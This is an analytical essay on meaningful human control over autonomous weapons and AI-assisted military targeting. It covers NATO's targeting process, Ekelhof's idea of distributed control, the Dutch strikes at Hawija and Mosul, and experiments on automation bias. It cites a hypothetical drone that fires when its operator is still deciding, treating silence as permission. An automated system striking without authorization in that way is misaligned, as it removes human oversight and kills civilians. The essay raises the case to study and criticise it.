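| Number of attacks | At most five munitions per order | Orders compared with munitions used |
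| Fixed limits | It cannot change its own area, time or targets, or learn in flight | Software design and attempts to break the limits |
| Training and information | The soldier has qualified and has recent pictures of the area | Training records, and a test on what the software mistakes for armour |
| Power to intervene | The soldier can abort the attack while the radio link works | Timed trials, including with jamming |
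| Responsible commander | One named officer sets the area, time and number | Signed order, stored with the launch log |

The time limit determines how out of date the commander's knowledge can become. Suppose a drone has just confirmed that the area is empty of civilians, and that civilian vehicles enter at random, one an hour on average. The chance that at least one enters during a search of t hours is 1 − e⁻ᵗ, which is about 28 per cent for 20 minutes and about 8 per cent for 5 minutes. Most of those vehicles would survive because the software would recognise them as civilian. But a commander who relies on the area being empty needs either the shorter limit or someone watching the road.

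A limit on the number of attacks has to apply to the commander's order rather than to each munition, since a munition can strike only once. Otherwise a commander could assess the area for one munition and then launch fifty.

The information requirement is harder to check than the others because a soldier can have the right documents without understanding them. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* treats awareness of the weapon and its surroundings as the basis for choosing the weapon, limiting its context and predicting what it will do. Soldiers can lack this awareness if they are poorly trained, trust the software too much or do not know what else is in the area. Trabucco suggests that an operator may also respond differently to a display that reads "95 per cent enemy" than to one that warns of a 5 per cent chance the target is not an enemy, although the probability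 is the same. An inspector should therefore test soldiers with the screen they will use in the field.

States disagree on whether operators must always be able to cancel an attack. This question is one reason Eklund concluded, in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, that the concept was not defined well enough to be the basis of regulation. The December draft avoided the question by requiring timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction. A munition with no radio link could comply by disarming after 20 minutes, even though nobody could stop it from hitting an ambulance before then.

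A soldier may also have very little time to use an abort button. If the munition dives from 500 metres away at 150 kilometres an hour, it hits after 12 seconds. Delays in the video and the return signal take up part of that time, and the soldier has to recognise the mistake in the rest. Inspectors should time the whole sequence with ordinary soldiers.

What the system does when the operator doesn't answer is just as important. Trabucco describes a hypothetical Reaper drone that requests authorisation from its operator to strike a vehicle about to enter a residential area. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. The operator could have refused, but the system treated silence as permission. A rule barring attacks when the operator hasn't answered would have prevented the strike, and testers could verify compliance in an afternoon.

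### Approval for every attack

The simplest rule would require a person to authorise each strike. Trabucco accepts that this would count as meaningful human control but objects that it negates the advantage of autonomy, which comes from removing slower and sometimes mistaken human decisions at that stage. Problems also arise when a person only supervises the system, because people struggle to keep up with a fast system or a swarm and lose concentration when a system does nothing for hours.

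She instead looks for control across the weapon's life. Developers set the boundaries of its behaviour, and planners decide whether to use it at all, perhaps in a desert or at sea but not in a city. Those who plan and supervise the attack then make further choices. This account describes well where people can influence the munition, and it explains why the area and time limits matter so much. Merel Ekelhof makes the related criticism that the formulas neglect how armed forces actually choose targets.

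But earlier control cannot always replace later control. The developer did not know that an aid convoy would take this road today, and the planner may have decided before the convoy left. Trabucco also does not claim that the stages together amount to meaningful human control.

The value of autonomy depends on the task. When a missile will hit a ship in seconds, waiting for approval could mean losing the ship. The munition has 20 minutes to find a tank, so a ten-second delay while a soldier looks at a picture usually makes little difference. The main disadvantage of requiring approval is that the munition cannot attack when the enemy jams the radio. An army that wants to do without approval should have to show that jamming or speed makes approval impractical in the conditions where it plans to use the weapon, not just that the software is faster than a soldier.

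Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose writing such distinctions into law as "if-then" rules, in which the mission, the place and the way the weapon performs its tasks determine the type of control the law requires. Their scale of human control has five levels. At the highest, a person selects the target and initiates the attack. At the next, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. The lower levels give more control to the machine. For the munition, a rule might require a soldier's approval wherever civilian vehicles are likely, but only strict limits on area and time over evacuated steppe. States would still argue about which areas belong in which category, but reconnaissance can often establish the relevant facts.

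### Verdiesen's framework for human oversight

The Dutch researcher Ilse Verdiesen developed the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework because much of the debate focused on one operator and one machine. The framework has three layers, each with a stage before, during and after deployment. The technical layer covers how the system behaves, the socio-technical layer covers the people who work with it, and the governance layer covers the institutions that supervise both.

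Verdiesen placed the Dutch armed forces' existing controls in these boxes and found at least one for every layer and stage. Before a mission, the UN or NATO issues a mandate. The targeting process and the rules of engagement turn political direction into instructions for the forces. During an attack, a forward air controller guides aircraft, while settings and guidance systems constrain the weapons. A post-mission review, an after-action report and a damage assessment follow.

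The controls therefore have gaps in what they cover. The mission mandate describes tasks but not the use of particular weapons. Verdiesen also cites Pesch (2015), who noted that engineers have no clearly defined body to answer to for their designs. Verdiesen adds that engineers' codes of conduct are often too weakly institutionalised to regulate them. An autonomous weapon makes both gaps more serious because its designers determine more of what happens in an attack. The forward air controller would also have little to do, since nobody guides the munition to a target after launch, and the damage assessment would be poor unless the munition transmitted pictures before impact.

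The master's thesis *Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025) tested the framework in the Dutch army using three policy documents and eleven interviews with operational, legal and technical staff. It found three weaknesses: thorough legal reviews before fielding are hard to carry out, the targeting cycle may delegate decisions to weapons that cannot reliably follow the law, and accountability erodes in reviews after use. The interviews cover one army and mostly concern weapons it might use in future, so they are better evidence of where staff expect problems than of how often problems occur.

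Schipper concludes that the framework is useful for finding gaps but does not prescribe how to close them. He also considers the Glassbox Framework, which translates norms into observable, auditable behaviour. It suits rules such as staying inside the search area, but is of limited use for distinction and proportionality. A ministry could still use the nine boxes to check the munition's requirements for omissions. The table above, for example, has no entry for the governance layer after deployment, so the ministry would have to add a review of the launch logs by someone outside the unit.

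### Oversight terms set by a supplier

A company that sells AI to the armed forces can try to set its own limits on its use. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

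Courts have ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

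Neither ruling obliges the government to accept a supplier's terms. The California decision protects a company from punishment for what it says, but does not give it a right to decide how the Pentagon uses its product. Anthropic can refuse to sell on terms it dislikes, but the government can then buy from another supplier and, under the September ruling, can also treat Anthropic as a risk.

The majority's reasoning also makes it harder for suppliers to give their terms practical effect. A promise about use is hard to enforce in a classified operation unless the supplier can see what the customer does, or can change or withdraw the model. The government may regard that ability as a danger, and the concern has some basis, since a commander needs to know that software will still work in the middle of a battle. If the army also wants the limits on area, time and targets, the maker of the munition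 could avoid this problem by building them into the product before the sale, with no way for the company to alter them afterwards.

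## Ekelhof on how human control works in targeting

Merel Ekelhof, who studied military targeting at VU University Amsterdam, describes human control as distributed over the people and stages of the targeting process. In the armed forces she studied, many people help to decide what to attack, often long before anyone loads a bomb, and the person who releases the bomb may decide very little. Most rules on human control, such as time limits and requirements for abort buttons, concern a weapon and its operator, and she thinks this focus is too narrow. If she is right, rules that cover only the weapon and its operator leave out many of the decisions that determine whether civilians die.

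### How Ekelhof studied targeting

Civilians rarely see how armed forces choose targets, because most of the documents are restricted. The Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs commissioned Ekelhof's research, and she had unusual access. For *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), she read restricted material, took part in targeting courses, conferences and wargames, and watched simulations and exercises. She also interviewed or talked informally with more than 50 practitioners of different nationalities, including commanders, legal advisers, intelligence officers, operators, the "targeteers" who develop targets and the "weaponeers" who match weapons to them.

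She needed these conversations because NATO's published targeting doctrine states that applying it takes judgement. *Choking Engine of War* (2022), a study of targeting in the 2003 Iraq war, similarly argues that doctrine is of limited use to scholars, who have often relied on it because wartime files are closed to them. Ekelhof learned more than doctrine alone could show, though from an exercise rather than a war.

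Outsiders can check only part of Ekelhof's evidence. The Dutch defence ministry cleared the article for release, and the interviewees' identities are confidential, although she offers a list of the offices she consulted. Her conclusion is also close to her sponsor's position. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the Dutch government held that commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack. This similarity is a good reason to test her account on cases she did not choose, though it is not evidence of interference, and the article contains plenty that a defence ministry might dislike.

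### The six phases of NATO targeting

NATO's targeting process starts after the North Atlantic Council, which represents the member states, has decided to intervene. The council sets the political objectives and any restrictions, in guidance that Ekelhof says is often very broad and vague. It also approves "target sets", which are categories such as air defences or military supplies. A joint force commander then takes over and runs the campaign. Ekelhof describes six phases, which overlap, and staff often have to return to earlier work. Suppose the target is an enemy military compound.

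In the first phase, the commander turns the council's guidance into specific tasks, in consultation with the commanders of the air, land, naval and special forces. The tasks come with restrictions, including on collateral damage. Staff should later be able to trace every target to one of these tasks. Ekelhof quotes US Air Force doctrine, which warns that people caught up in the daily routine can forget the objectives and slide into "blind target servicing".

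In the second phase, target development, staff establish what the compound is, whether the intelligence about it is correct, and whether the law and the rules of engagement allow an attack. The commander then decides whether to put the compound on the list of approved targets.

In the third phase, specialists work out which weapons, and how many, would have the desired effect on the compound. They also prepare a collateral damage estimate and recommend precautions. The estimate informs the commander's judgement on proportionality but cannot replace it, because it forecasts only the harm to civilians and not the military advantage.

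In the fourth phase, the joint force commander gives final approval, decides which capability to use against the compound, and assigns the attack to one of the forces, in this case the air force. Any restrictions from the earlier phases go with the assignment.

In the fifth phase, the air planners repeat the earlier steps in more detail, including the feasible precautions required by law, and a crew carries out the attack. Execution has its own cycle: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The debate about autonomous weapons mostly concerns this cycle, which is the first point in the process when anyone uses a weapon.

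In the sixth phase, staff assess whether the attack worked and whether it was lawful, and the results feed into the next round of objectives. Ekelhof warns that civilian harm may not be visible from the air and that someone may have to check on the ground. Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* reports that, in an internal US review, assessments based on aerial video had missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where investigators on the ground later found them. An army that relies on such video will learn little from its mistakes when it sets its next objectives.

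Ekelhof leaves out self-defence because a crew under attack has no time for an elaborate process. This is a large omission, since many autonomous weapons now in service shoot down missiles aimed at ships and bases. Her account fits weapons like loitering munitions, which an army sends out to look for targets, much better than it fits these defensive systems.

### How a target gets onto the list

Ekelhof examines target development most closely because that is where people select targets. She divides it into five functions, which staff cannot easily separate in practice.

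**Analysis.** Specialists study how an enemy system works as a whole and where it is vulnerable, which can take many months. Bombing the wrong part of an oil refinery, for example, could start a huge fire, endanger the population and leave the refinery beyond repair, so planners may need one expert on refineries and another on disabling them without explosives. Ideally, the work begins in peacetime, but it is politically awkward for NATO to analyse targets in a country it is not fighting. Member states do some of this work themselves and share the results, often with strict limits.

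During **vetting**, staff check that the intelligence is correct and that the target serves the function recorded in its file. Since the analysis may be months old, they have to keep updating it. Ekelhof warns that skipping this step could lead to attacks on the wrong target and violations of the law.

Staff then validate the target by asking whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with international law and the rules of engagement. They consider the risk of collateral damage, any political or cultural sensitivity, and what would happen if they left the target alone. They also check that the attack would not interfere with other operations or hit friendly forces.

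The air, land, naval and special forces nominate validated targets for the joint target list. Listing a target does not authorise an attack on it. Staff still have to clear each target against the law, the rules of engagement and the restrictions that individual NATO members impose on their own forces.

During prioritisation, a working group reviews the targets, usually several times, and sends the finished files to the Joint Targeting Coordination Board. Legal and political advisers normally attend, along with representatives of the different forces and participating countries. The chief targeteer, the legal adviser and the director of operations brief the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends each target. The commander might suspend a target because the intelligence is insufficient. Approved targets go on the joint prioritised target list, with the proposed means of attack and any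 extra restrictions on weapons.

The commander, not the targeting board, makes the decision after hearing a lawyer who can object but, on Ekelhof's account, has no vote. In the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons, by contrast, three officials must all agree. They also review a type of weapon that soldiers may use thousands of times, whereas the targeting board considers a particular compound.

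The ICRC calls selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions" of a weapon. Ekelhof replies that people at headquarters also select targets, and may do so before anyone has considered which weapon to use. She therefore wants the debate to move from autonomous weapons to autonomous targeting, which includes software that isn't part of a weapon.

Much of that software would be used in intelligence. One Pentagon intelligence specialist told Ekelhof that targeting is 85 to 90 per cent intelligence work. She does not vouch for the figure, but she gives good reasons why armed forces want to automate this work. Monitoring and reporting on the video from one drone took at least three technicians, and analysts spent 80 per cent of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the results into spreadsheets. NATO members had also run out of prepared targets within days or weeks in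 the Balkans, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State.

A program that takes over the counting also affects what reaches the board. If it labels a scene "weapon" or "hostile intent", or omits one because it looks unimportant, it changes what the analysts know before any human makes a decision. Ekelhof made this argument in 2018, when most diplomats were discussing weapons, and it still applies. Israel's later use of target-listing software in Gaza raised the same problem.

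### The F-16 over the compound

In a 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Ekelhof tested the idea of meaningful human control on a case without an autonomous weapon. An F-16 pilot on a routine mission bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The aircraft carries JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves to a set of coordinates by GPS.

Before take-off the pilot receives a target package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the exact points to hit, the recommended weapons, a weather forecast and a collateral damage estimate. The estimated risk is low as long as the pilot follows the prescribed precautions. The mission then goes through the execution cycle:

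| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Find | The pilot flies towards coordinates that are already in the aircraft's computer |
| Fix | The sensors would normally confirm the target, but in this weather the pilot typically does not see it and relies on the earlier validation |
| Track | The compound does not move, so the pilot mostly keeps navigating |
| Target | The coordinates go into the system; because the estimated risk is low, the pilot may not have to ask for approval in flight |
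| Engage | The computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb guides itself |
| Assess | Staff may be able to establish only where the bomb landed, and need other sources to learn what it did |

The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyses whether the attack is lawful. The pilot trusts superiors to have approved a lawful target, the aircraft to give the right release time, and the bomb to reach the coordinates.

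The campaign group Article 36 has said that pressing a fire button when a computer indicates it, without understanding or awareness, is not enough for meaningful human control. But the pilot here does know what the bomb is for and what it should hit, at least if the briefing was good. In a similar case, Just Security's *Defining Meaningful Human Control* treats a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range as having meaningful control, although that pilot has only seconds and never sees the enemy.

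Ekelhof leaves the question open because she thinks it may be the wrong one. She would ask instead whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions. A strict rule that operators must see and understand each target would prohibit the attack in this case, an ordinary one from a manned aircraft, which few governments consider unlawful. If the rule allows earlier approval to make up for what the pilot does not know, it has to cover the people who gave that approval.

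The case is a composite that Ekelhof built largely from interviews, so it cannot show how often pilots know this little. But one realistic example is enough to show that control can lie almost entirely outside the cockpit.

It shows less about autonomous weapons. In the F-16 case, somebody examined this particular compound, a lawyer could object to it, and a commander approved it. When a soldier launches the loitering munition, nobody has examined the vehicle it will hit. Staff may have approved "tanks and troop carriers in this area", which is closer to one of the council's target sets than to an entry on the commander's list. Neither the pilot nor the soldier sees the target, but other people have done much more to check the pilot's target beforehand.

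### Distributed control

In the same blog post, Ekelhof proposes describing human control as "distributed control", shared by people, and sometimes technologies, in different phases of targeting. Some people set objectives, others develop and approve targets, and others estimate harm or choose weapons. There may be no single moment when one person makes the ultimate decision. She argues that meaningful human control could still set the threshold of acceptable behaviour, but only if people apply it to the whole process.

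Distribution also means that people early in the process limit what others can do later. If an analyst's software omits the school next to the compound from the file, the lawyer at the board cannot raise it. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* compares people and technologies to links in a chain for this reason. Ekelhof does not conclude that automation must reduce human control. Software gives the commander more control if it detects a school that a tired analyst would have missed, and less if it omits one.

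In the blog post, which she adapted from an article she was still writing, she argues that meaningful human control is "not the only, or best, approach" to describing the human role and assessing how a weapon's autonomy affects targeting. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), published in the journal *Global Policy*, extends the argument to governing the challenges that autonomous weapons raise. This is a bigger claim, because showing that lawyers have described targeting badly does not show that they should regulate it differently.

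Her doctoral thesis, *The Distributed Conduct of War* (2019), extends the idea to legal compliance. If many people decide, many people also apply the law. A targeteer who follows the procedure for checking a target's identity, for example, helps the army obey the rule of distinction, perhaps without thinking about the rule.

*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* goes further than Ekelhof. It argues that agency is distributed between people and AI and emerges from their interaction, so it can't be understood by studying either separately. This may describe an analyst who has worked with a program for months well enough to be useful, but it is a risky basis for law because a court can punish the analyst but not the interaction.

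### Decision support at every level

Ekelhof later joined the US Department of Defense as a senior adviser in its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. In November 2024 she spoke at a colloquium on IHL in Bruges. Her paper in the proceedings, *AI-enabled decision-support systems (AI DSS) in the military decision-making process* (2025), goes through targeting again and identifies where such software could be used. It divides the process into five parts instead of NATO's six phases.

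| Part of the process | How the law enters | What the software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic and political | Rules of engagement turn legal and political limits into orders; target sets and no-strike lists begin to separate military from civilian objects | Analyse troop movements; label sites as military or protected |
| Operational | Lawyers help to filter targets and advise the commander at the board | Find objects and patterns; draft no-strike lists; keep track of normal civilian life in an area |
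| Tactical | Planners apply similar considerations to the time, direction and effects of one attack | Predict events; propose alternatives if an aircraft is lost or ammunition runs low |
| Execution | Positive identification serves distinction; the collateral damage estimate informs proportionality and precautions | Detect and classify objects; warn that civilians have entered the area |
| Assessment | Staff ask whether the strike hit the right target and whether its effects were proportionate | Monitor the site; look for indirect signs of the attack's effects |

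The strategic row is easy to overlook, but a mistake in a target set or a no-strike list can affect every attack that relies on it, whereas a mistake during execution affects one attack. If software wrongly labels a warehouse as military before the campaign begins, a pilot may receive its coordinates months later, looking like any others and already approved several times.

Ekelhof also warns that procedures such as positive identification and the collateral damage estimate are "not equivalent to compliance with legal principles". They are tools for applying the law. Staff can follow the estimate procedure correctly but use old information about who lives in a building, and the commander can still order an unlawful attack. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) predicts that this danger will grow with AI, because commanders who rely too heavily on computed results may stop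 making the contextual judgement that proportionality requires.

Ekelhof counts poor integration as a major risk, since even a tool that performs well can do harm if nobody has trained its users or fitted it properly into their work. She was working for a department that buys such tools, so her optimism about their benefits deserves some caution, and her warning about integration carries more weight.

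### Two Dutch strikes that passed through the process

Two attacks by Dutch F-16s in Iraq show what can happen when a pilot relies on approvals given elsewhere. Both took place during the campaign against Islamic State, before Ekelhof published her case, and she does not use either.

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija. The bombs detonated the explosives stored inside, and the much larger blast killed at least 70 civilians. The US military's summary of its investigation, *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), lists 136 buildings as destroyed and 127 as severely damaged.

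*Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations*, from the same investigation, records that during vetting the CIA agreed the site probably belonged to Islamic State, but warned of possible collateral damage because a residential neighbourhood was next to it. On 28 May the working group approved the target for further development, and five days later the aircraft attacked. DutchNews.nl (2020), citing defence ministry documents, reported that Dutch commanders had also heard that the impact could exceed the official collateral damage estimate. They went ahead because they did not expect the additional harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

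As a further safeguard, the Netherlands had a "red card holder", an officer who could refuse an attack on the country's behalf. But this officer had little on which to base a refusal. A Dutch commission of inquiry found that the military had no intelligence of its own on the target, no means of verifying what the Americans provided, and no military lawyer present to advise the officer. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025), which summarises the findings, describes the coalition as based entirely on trust.

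The second attack hit a university building in Mosul in March 2016 and killed seven civilians. American intelligence had identified the building as housing for Islamic State members and their families. According to Just Security, the Dutch investigation found that the intelligence and the collateral damage estimate were both seven weeks old. By the time of the attack, the fighters appeared to have left, and two families were moving out to escape the bombing. Staff had kept within the coalition's maximum permitted delay and still sent the pilot to bomb civilians.

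These cases support Ekelhof's main point. A rule requiring a better view for the pilot or an abort button on the bomb would not have dealt with the missing lawyer in the first case or the old file in the second. Better sensors might have revealed the families in Mosul, but only if someone had used them to question a target the process had already approved.

The same cases suggest that distributed control is not necessarily good control. Several checks provide much less protection than they seem to if they all use the same information. Suppose three reviewers each catch 80 per cent of wrong targets. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, of wrong targets get past all three. If they all read the same faulty file and miss the same targets, 20 per cent get past, as many as with a single reviewer. The Belgrade embassy bombing followed the second pattern.

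Lindsay (2017), in *Target Practice*, adds that people who do targeting can build representations of the world that amplify their own biases. An analyst who expects a building to be a headquarters sees its visitors as couriers, and reports of couriers then strengthen the case that it is a headquarters. Each report looks like new evidence, although it largely follows from the original assumption.

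Ekelhof can answer that she describes the process as prone to human error, calls mistakes inevitable, and offers it as a framework for analysing control. That answer defends her description, but it would not justify states using the description to argue that an autonomous weapon needs no more human control than current practice provides, since current practice may provide too little.

### Whether earlier control is enough

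Amoroso and Tamburrini criticize the Dutch government's position rather than Ekelhof by name, but their criticism applies to any theory that gives much weight to planning. They call control at the planning stage "overly permissive". Such control helps little in dynamic targeting, when forces attack targets that appear during an operation, and Amoroso and Tamburrini consider it deeply problematic if a weapon then acts without restraint among civilians.

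They accept the argument when planners already know that a target exists and where it is. People have then in effect made the decision beforehand, so a program could select the target and a person would only have to approve the attack. But they treat loitering, swarming and learned decision-making as reasons for more control, because these make a weapon less predictable. On their scale, a pilot bombing a compound that planners have mapped may be acceptable, but the munition searching alone for 20 minutes is not.

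Ekelhof replies in the blog post that dynamic targeting uses largely the same steps in less time, and still depends on strategy, law and rules of engagement that others set earlier. The pilot may have a very different role in ensuring that the attack is lawful, but control remains distributed. This is correct but does not answer the objection, because compressing the process removes much of what made the earlier approval valuable. A legal adviser who has had the compound's file for a week can ask for another source, but may have nothing to read about a lorry that appeared four minutes ago. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* is more careful and leaves the special problems of autonomy in dynamic targeting to later work.

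Supporters of meaningful human control complain instead that Ekelhof attacks a narrower idea than theirs. A contributor to early versions of the concept argues, in an essay published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that it never required physical control over an autonomous weapon and that it also covered the "systems, processes, and doctrines" that uphold human control beyond the single engagement. The campaigners' original wording did mention what planners should know, but it also demanded control "over individual attacks", and much of the diplomatic debate concentrated on that demand.

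Ekelhof accepts a threshold for human control, and her critics accept that institutions help to meet it, so the two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. They still disagree about whether control at one stage can make up for its absence at another. The most sensible answer depends on what a person at the later stage would have learned. The pilot's inability to see the compound matters little if the compound cannot move and its use is unlikely to change overnight. But if a bus can drive into the search area a minute after launch, earlier approval cannot replace a person who would see the bus.

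### Who is responsible when many people decide

Spreading decisions over many people gives each of them an excuse. The pilot in Ekelhof's case can say that others approved the compound, the analyst that someone else ordered the attack, and the commander that the file looked sound. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect people involved with autonomous weapons, including commanders, operators, programmers and legal reviewers, to point to their limited roles in the same way. Criminal responsibility usually depends on what a person intended, knew or recklessly ignored, and in a long process perhaps nobody knew enough to be guilty.

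Ekelhof warns that new technology could shift responsibility towards superiors or developers, and could leave nobody accountable if armed forces introduce it without thinking through the effects. But she offers no rule for allocating blame, so her theory explains how the problem arises better than how to solve it.

One reply is that armed forces distribute work more widely than authority. Dozens of people may contribute to the file on the compound, but one commander approves it at the board, and someone has the authority to permit the attack. Ekelhof's description makes these people easy to identify. Wood (2025) makes a compatible argument in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that a person can use an autonomous system to extend their own will, and so remain responsible for what it does. The officer who signs the order setting the loitering munition's area, time and targets would answer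 for sending it there.

This only works if the officer had the information and the power to decide differently. Punishing the Dutch red card holder for failing to check American intelligence would be unfair if the ministry had given the officer no way to check it. The failure would then lie with whoever sent the officer to the headquarters without a lawyer or an analyst, and criminal law is not well suited to punishing poor staffing. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, accepts that people and machines share control in modern targeting, and argues that the framework for war crimes needs rethinking to fit the errors that result from this sharing.

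The lack of a culprit after a tragedy does not always mean there is a gap in accountability, however. The American investigation of Hawija found that the attack had probably killed civilians but that the forces had complied with the law of armed conflict. Both findings can be true because proportionality depends on the harm that commanders expect. But when many people contribute to that expectation, somebody has to reconstruct who expected what before anyone can say whether the attack was lawful.

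### Wars that leave less time

Ekelhof's evidence comes from NATO doctrine and mostly Western practitioners, and she concentrates on deliberate targeting, in which staff have time to prepare. She cannot show that control works this way in the Russian or Chinese armed forces, or in an armed group with no targeting board. Her statement that control is distributed "in any case" goes beyond her evidence. It is probably true in a weak sense, since even a small drone team depends on whoever supplied the drone and told the team where to fly it, but such a team may have none of the legal checks that make the NATO process worth describing.

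The process may also change within NATO. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) urges European forces to delegate more authority to attack faster and on a larger scale, while keeping strong safeguards for civilians. Delegation would move decisions from the commander's board to people closer to the fighting. Control would still be distributed, but among fewer people, who would have less time, and fewer of them would have a lawyer present.

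Ekelhof warned in 2018 that states might abandon their self-imposed limits in a major war if their enemies accepted greater risks. A state that relies on its planning process to justify less control over a weapon should therefore have to show that the process would survive the kind of war it intends to use the weapon in. It could not show this with an exercise that gives staff a week for each target.

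### Examining the process as well as the weapon

A certificate for the loitering munition should list what the weapon's safety depends on in the targeting process. If the testers assumed that a drone had checked the road within the past half hour, the certificate should list that assumption, name the person who must confirm it, and prohibit a launch without that confirmation. Cummings's proposal to certify targets as well as weapons is a step toward this, and the targeting board already does a version of it for planned attacks. But the Mosul strike shows that approval must expire. After the investigation into that strike, the Dutch committee recommended that planners assess the time between the last intelligence update and the use of a weapon.

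For decision-support systems, certifiers should test the staff and the software together. They could put a known error into an exercise, such as a school labelled as a barracks, and record whether the analysts, the lawyer or the commander notices. They should repeat the test with less time and with an analyst missing. If everyone relies on the same label, their three approvals amount to a single check. Certifiers would also have to test again regularly, because armed forces keep modifying, retraining and fine-tuning their models, as *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026) describes.

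Review panels need much more than the aircraft's video. For an attack like Hawija, a panel would need the target file, the vetting comments, the collateral damage estimate with its date, and a record of what the commander and the red card holder saw. If software ranked or labelled the target, the panel would also need the version in use and what it displayed. The panel should be able to question analysts and lawyers as well as the pilot.

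Panels should not accept a ministry's summary of these records. DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports that the Dutch commission found the defence minister had given parliament incomplete and incorrect information about Hawija, including about how the weapons were deployed. Access is even harder in a coalition because the country that drops the bomb may never have held the file. The Netherlands has since promised to include legal and intelligence expertise in its approval of all strikes and, before operations begin, to seek agreements with its usual partners on reporting civilian casualties. Such agreements should also require the partner that develops a target to preserve the file and hand it over, since a Dutch panel cannot order the United States to do so afterwards.

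## Human approval of targets suggested by AI

Armed forces that use AI to find targets usually say that a person approves every target. Approval protects civilians only if that person would notice a wrong suggestion and has the time and authority to stop the attack. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses had told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control.

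### Why reviewers miss wrong suggestions

If software wrongly labels a clinic as an enemy headquarters, an analyst with all day to check the building will probably notice the mistake. But software can suggest targets much faster than an army can train analysts to check them. According to The Cipher Brief's *Futuristic targeting is already here*, Israel's armed forces reportedly went from identifying 10 targets in ten days to identifying 100. With the same number of analysts, each target would get a tenth of the review time.

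Short deadlines also limit what a reviewer can check. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, describes commanders who have ninety seconds to consider suggestions they must answer for but cannot fully audit. In that time, an analyst can look at a picture and read a summary, but cannot send a drone back to a clinic for another look.

The summary may not help much, because if it doesn't show which phone call or visitor led to the label, the analyst can check only whether it makes sense. cep warns that language models write fluent, confident prose even when they are wrong, which makes a mistake hard to tell from a sound recommendation. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), which largely defends current practice, warns that reviewers may validate a model's logic instead of challenging it.

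People also check less carefully when they think someone else has already checked. The analyst assumes that engineers tested the software, and the commander assumes that the analyst examined the building. A good record strengthens these assumptions, because after 200 sound suggestions in a row, carefully checking the next one seems like a waste of time. A 2016 review found that people made more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

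### Experiments with wrong advice

The best recent evidence from a military sample comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

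In the easier trials, where participants could see everything they needed, cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. These figures are adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task. The 95 per cent confidence intervals (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public) do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

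Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the gap, though they say they cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI had become much more familiar. The cadets were also volunteers who made ten decisions each with no lives at stake, and an analyst tired from a night shift might do worse.

Cadets changed their answers almost as often for a human analyst (6.1 per cent) as for an AI (6.5 per cent), so much of what looks like trust in machines may be ordinary deference to advice. They changed them nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). The advice was no better in those cases, because it was right or wrong at random whatever the description, although the researchers regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. A certificate could likewise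 make soldiers trust software more, even when they use it outside the conditions the certificate covers.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates distrust, because it counts everyone who kept their answer and, judging by the number of trials, seems to include people who were right from the start.

Still, people too often reject AI advice that is right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Explaining the AI's answers did not improve expert dermatologists' results.

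In targeting, following wrong advice is the greater danger, and both studies may understate it. They measure whether people abandon a judgement they have already made, but a targeting analyst often sees the software's label first and never forms a separate view.

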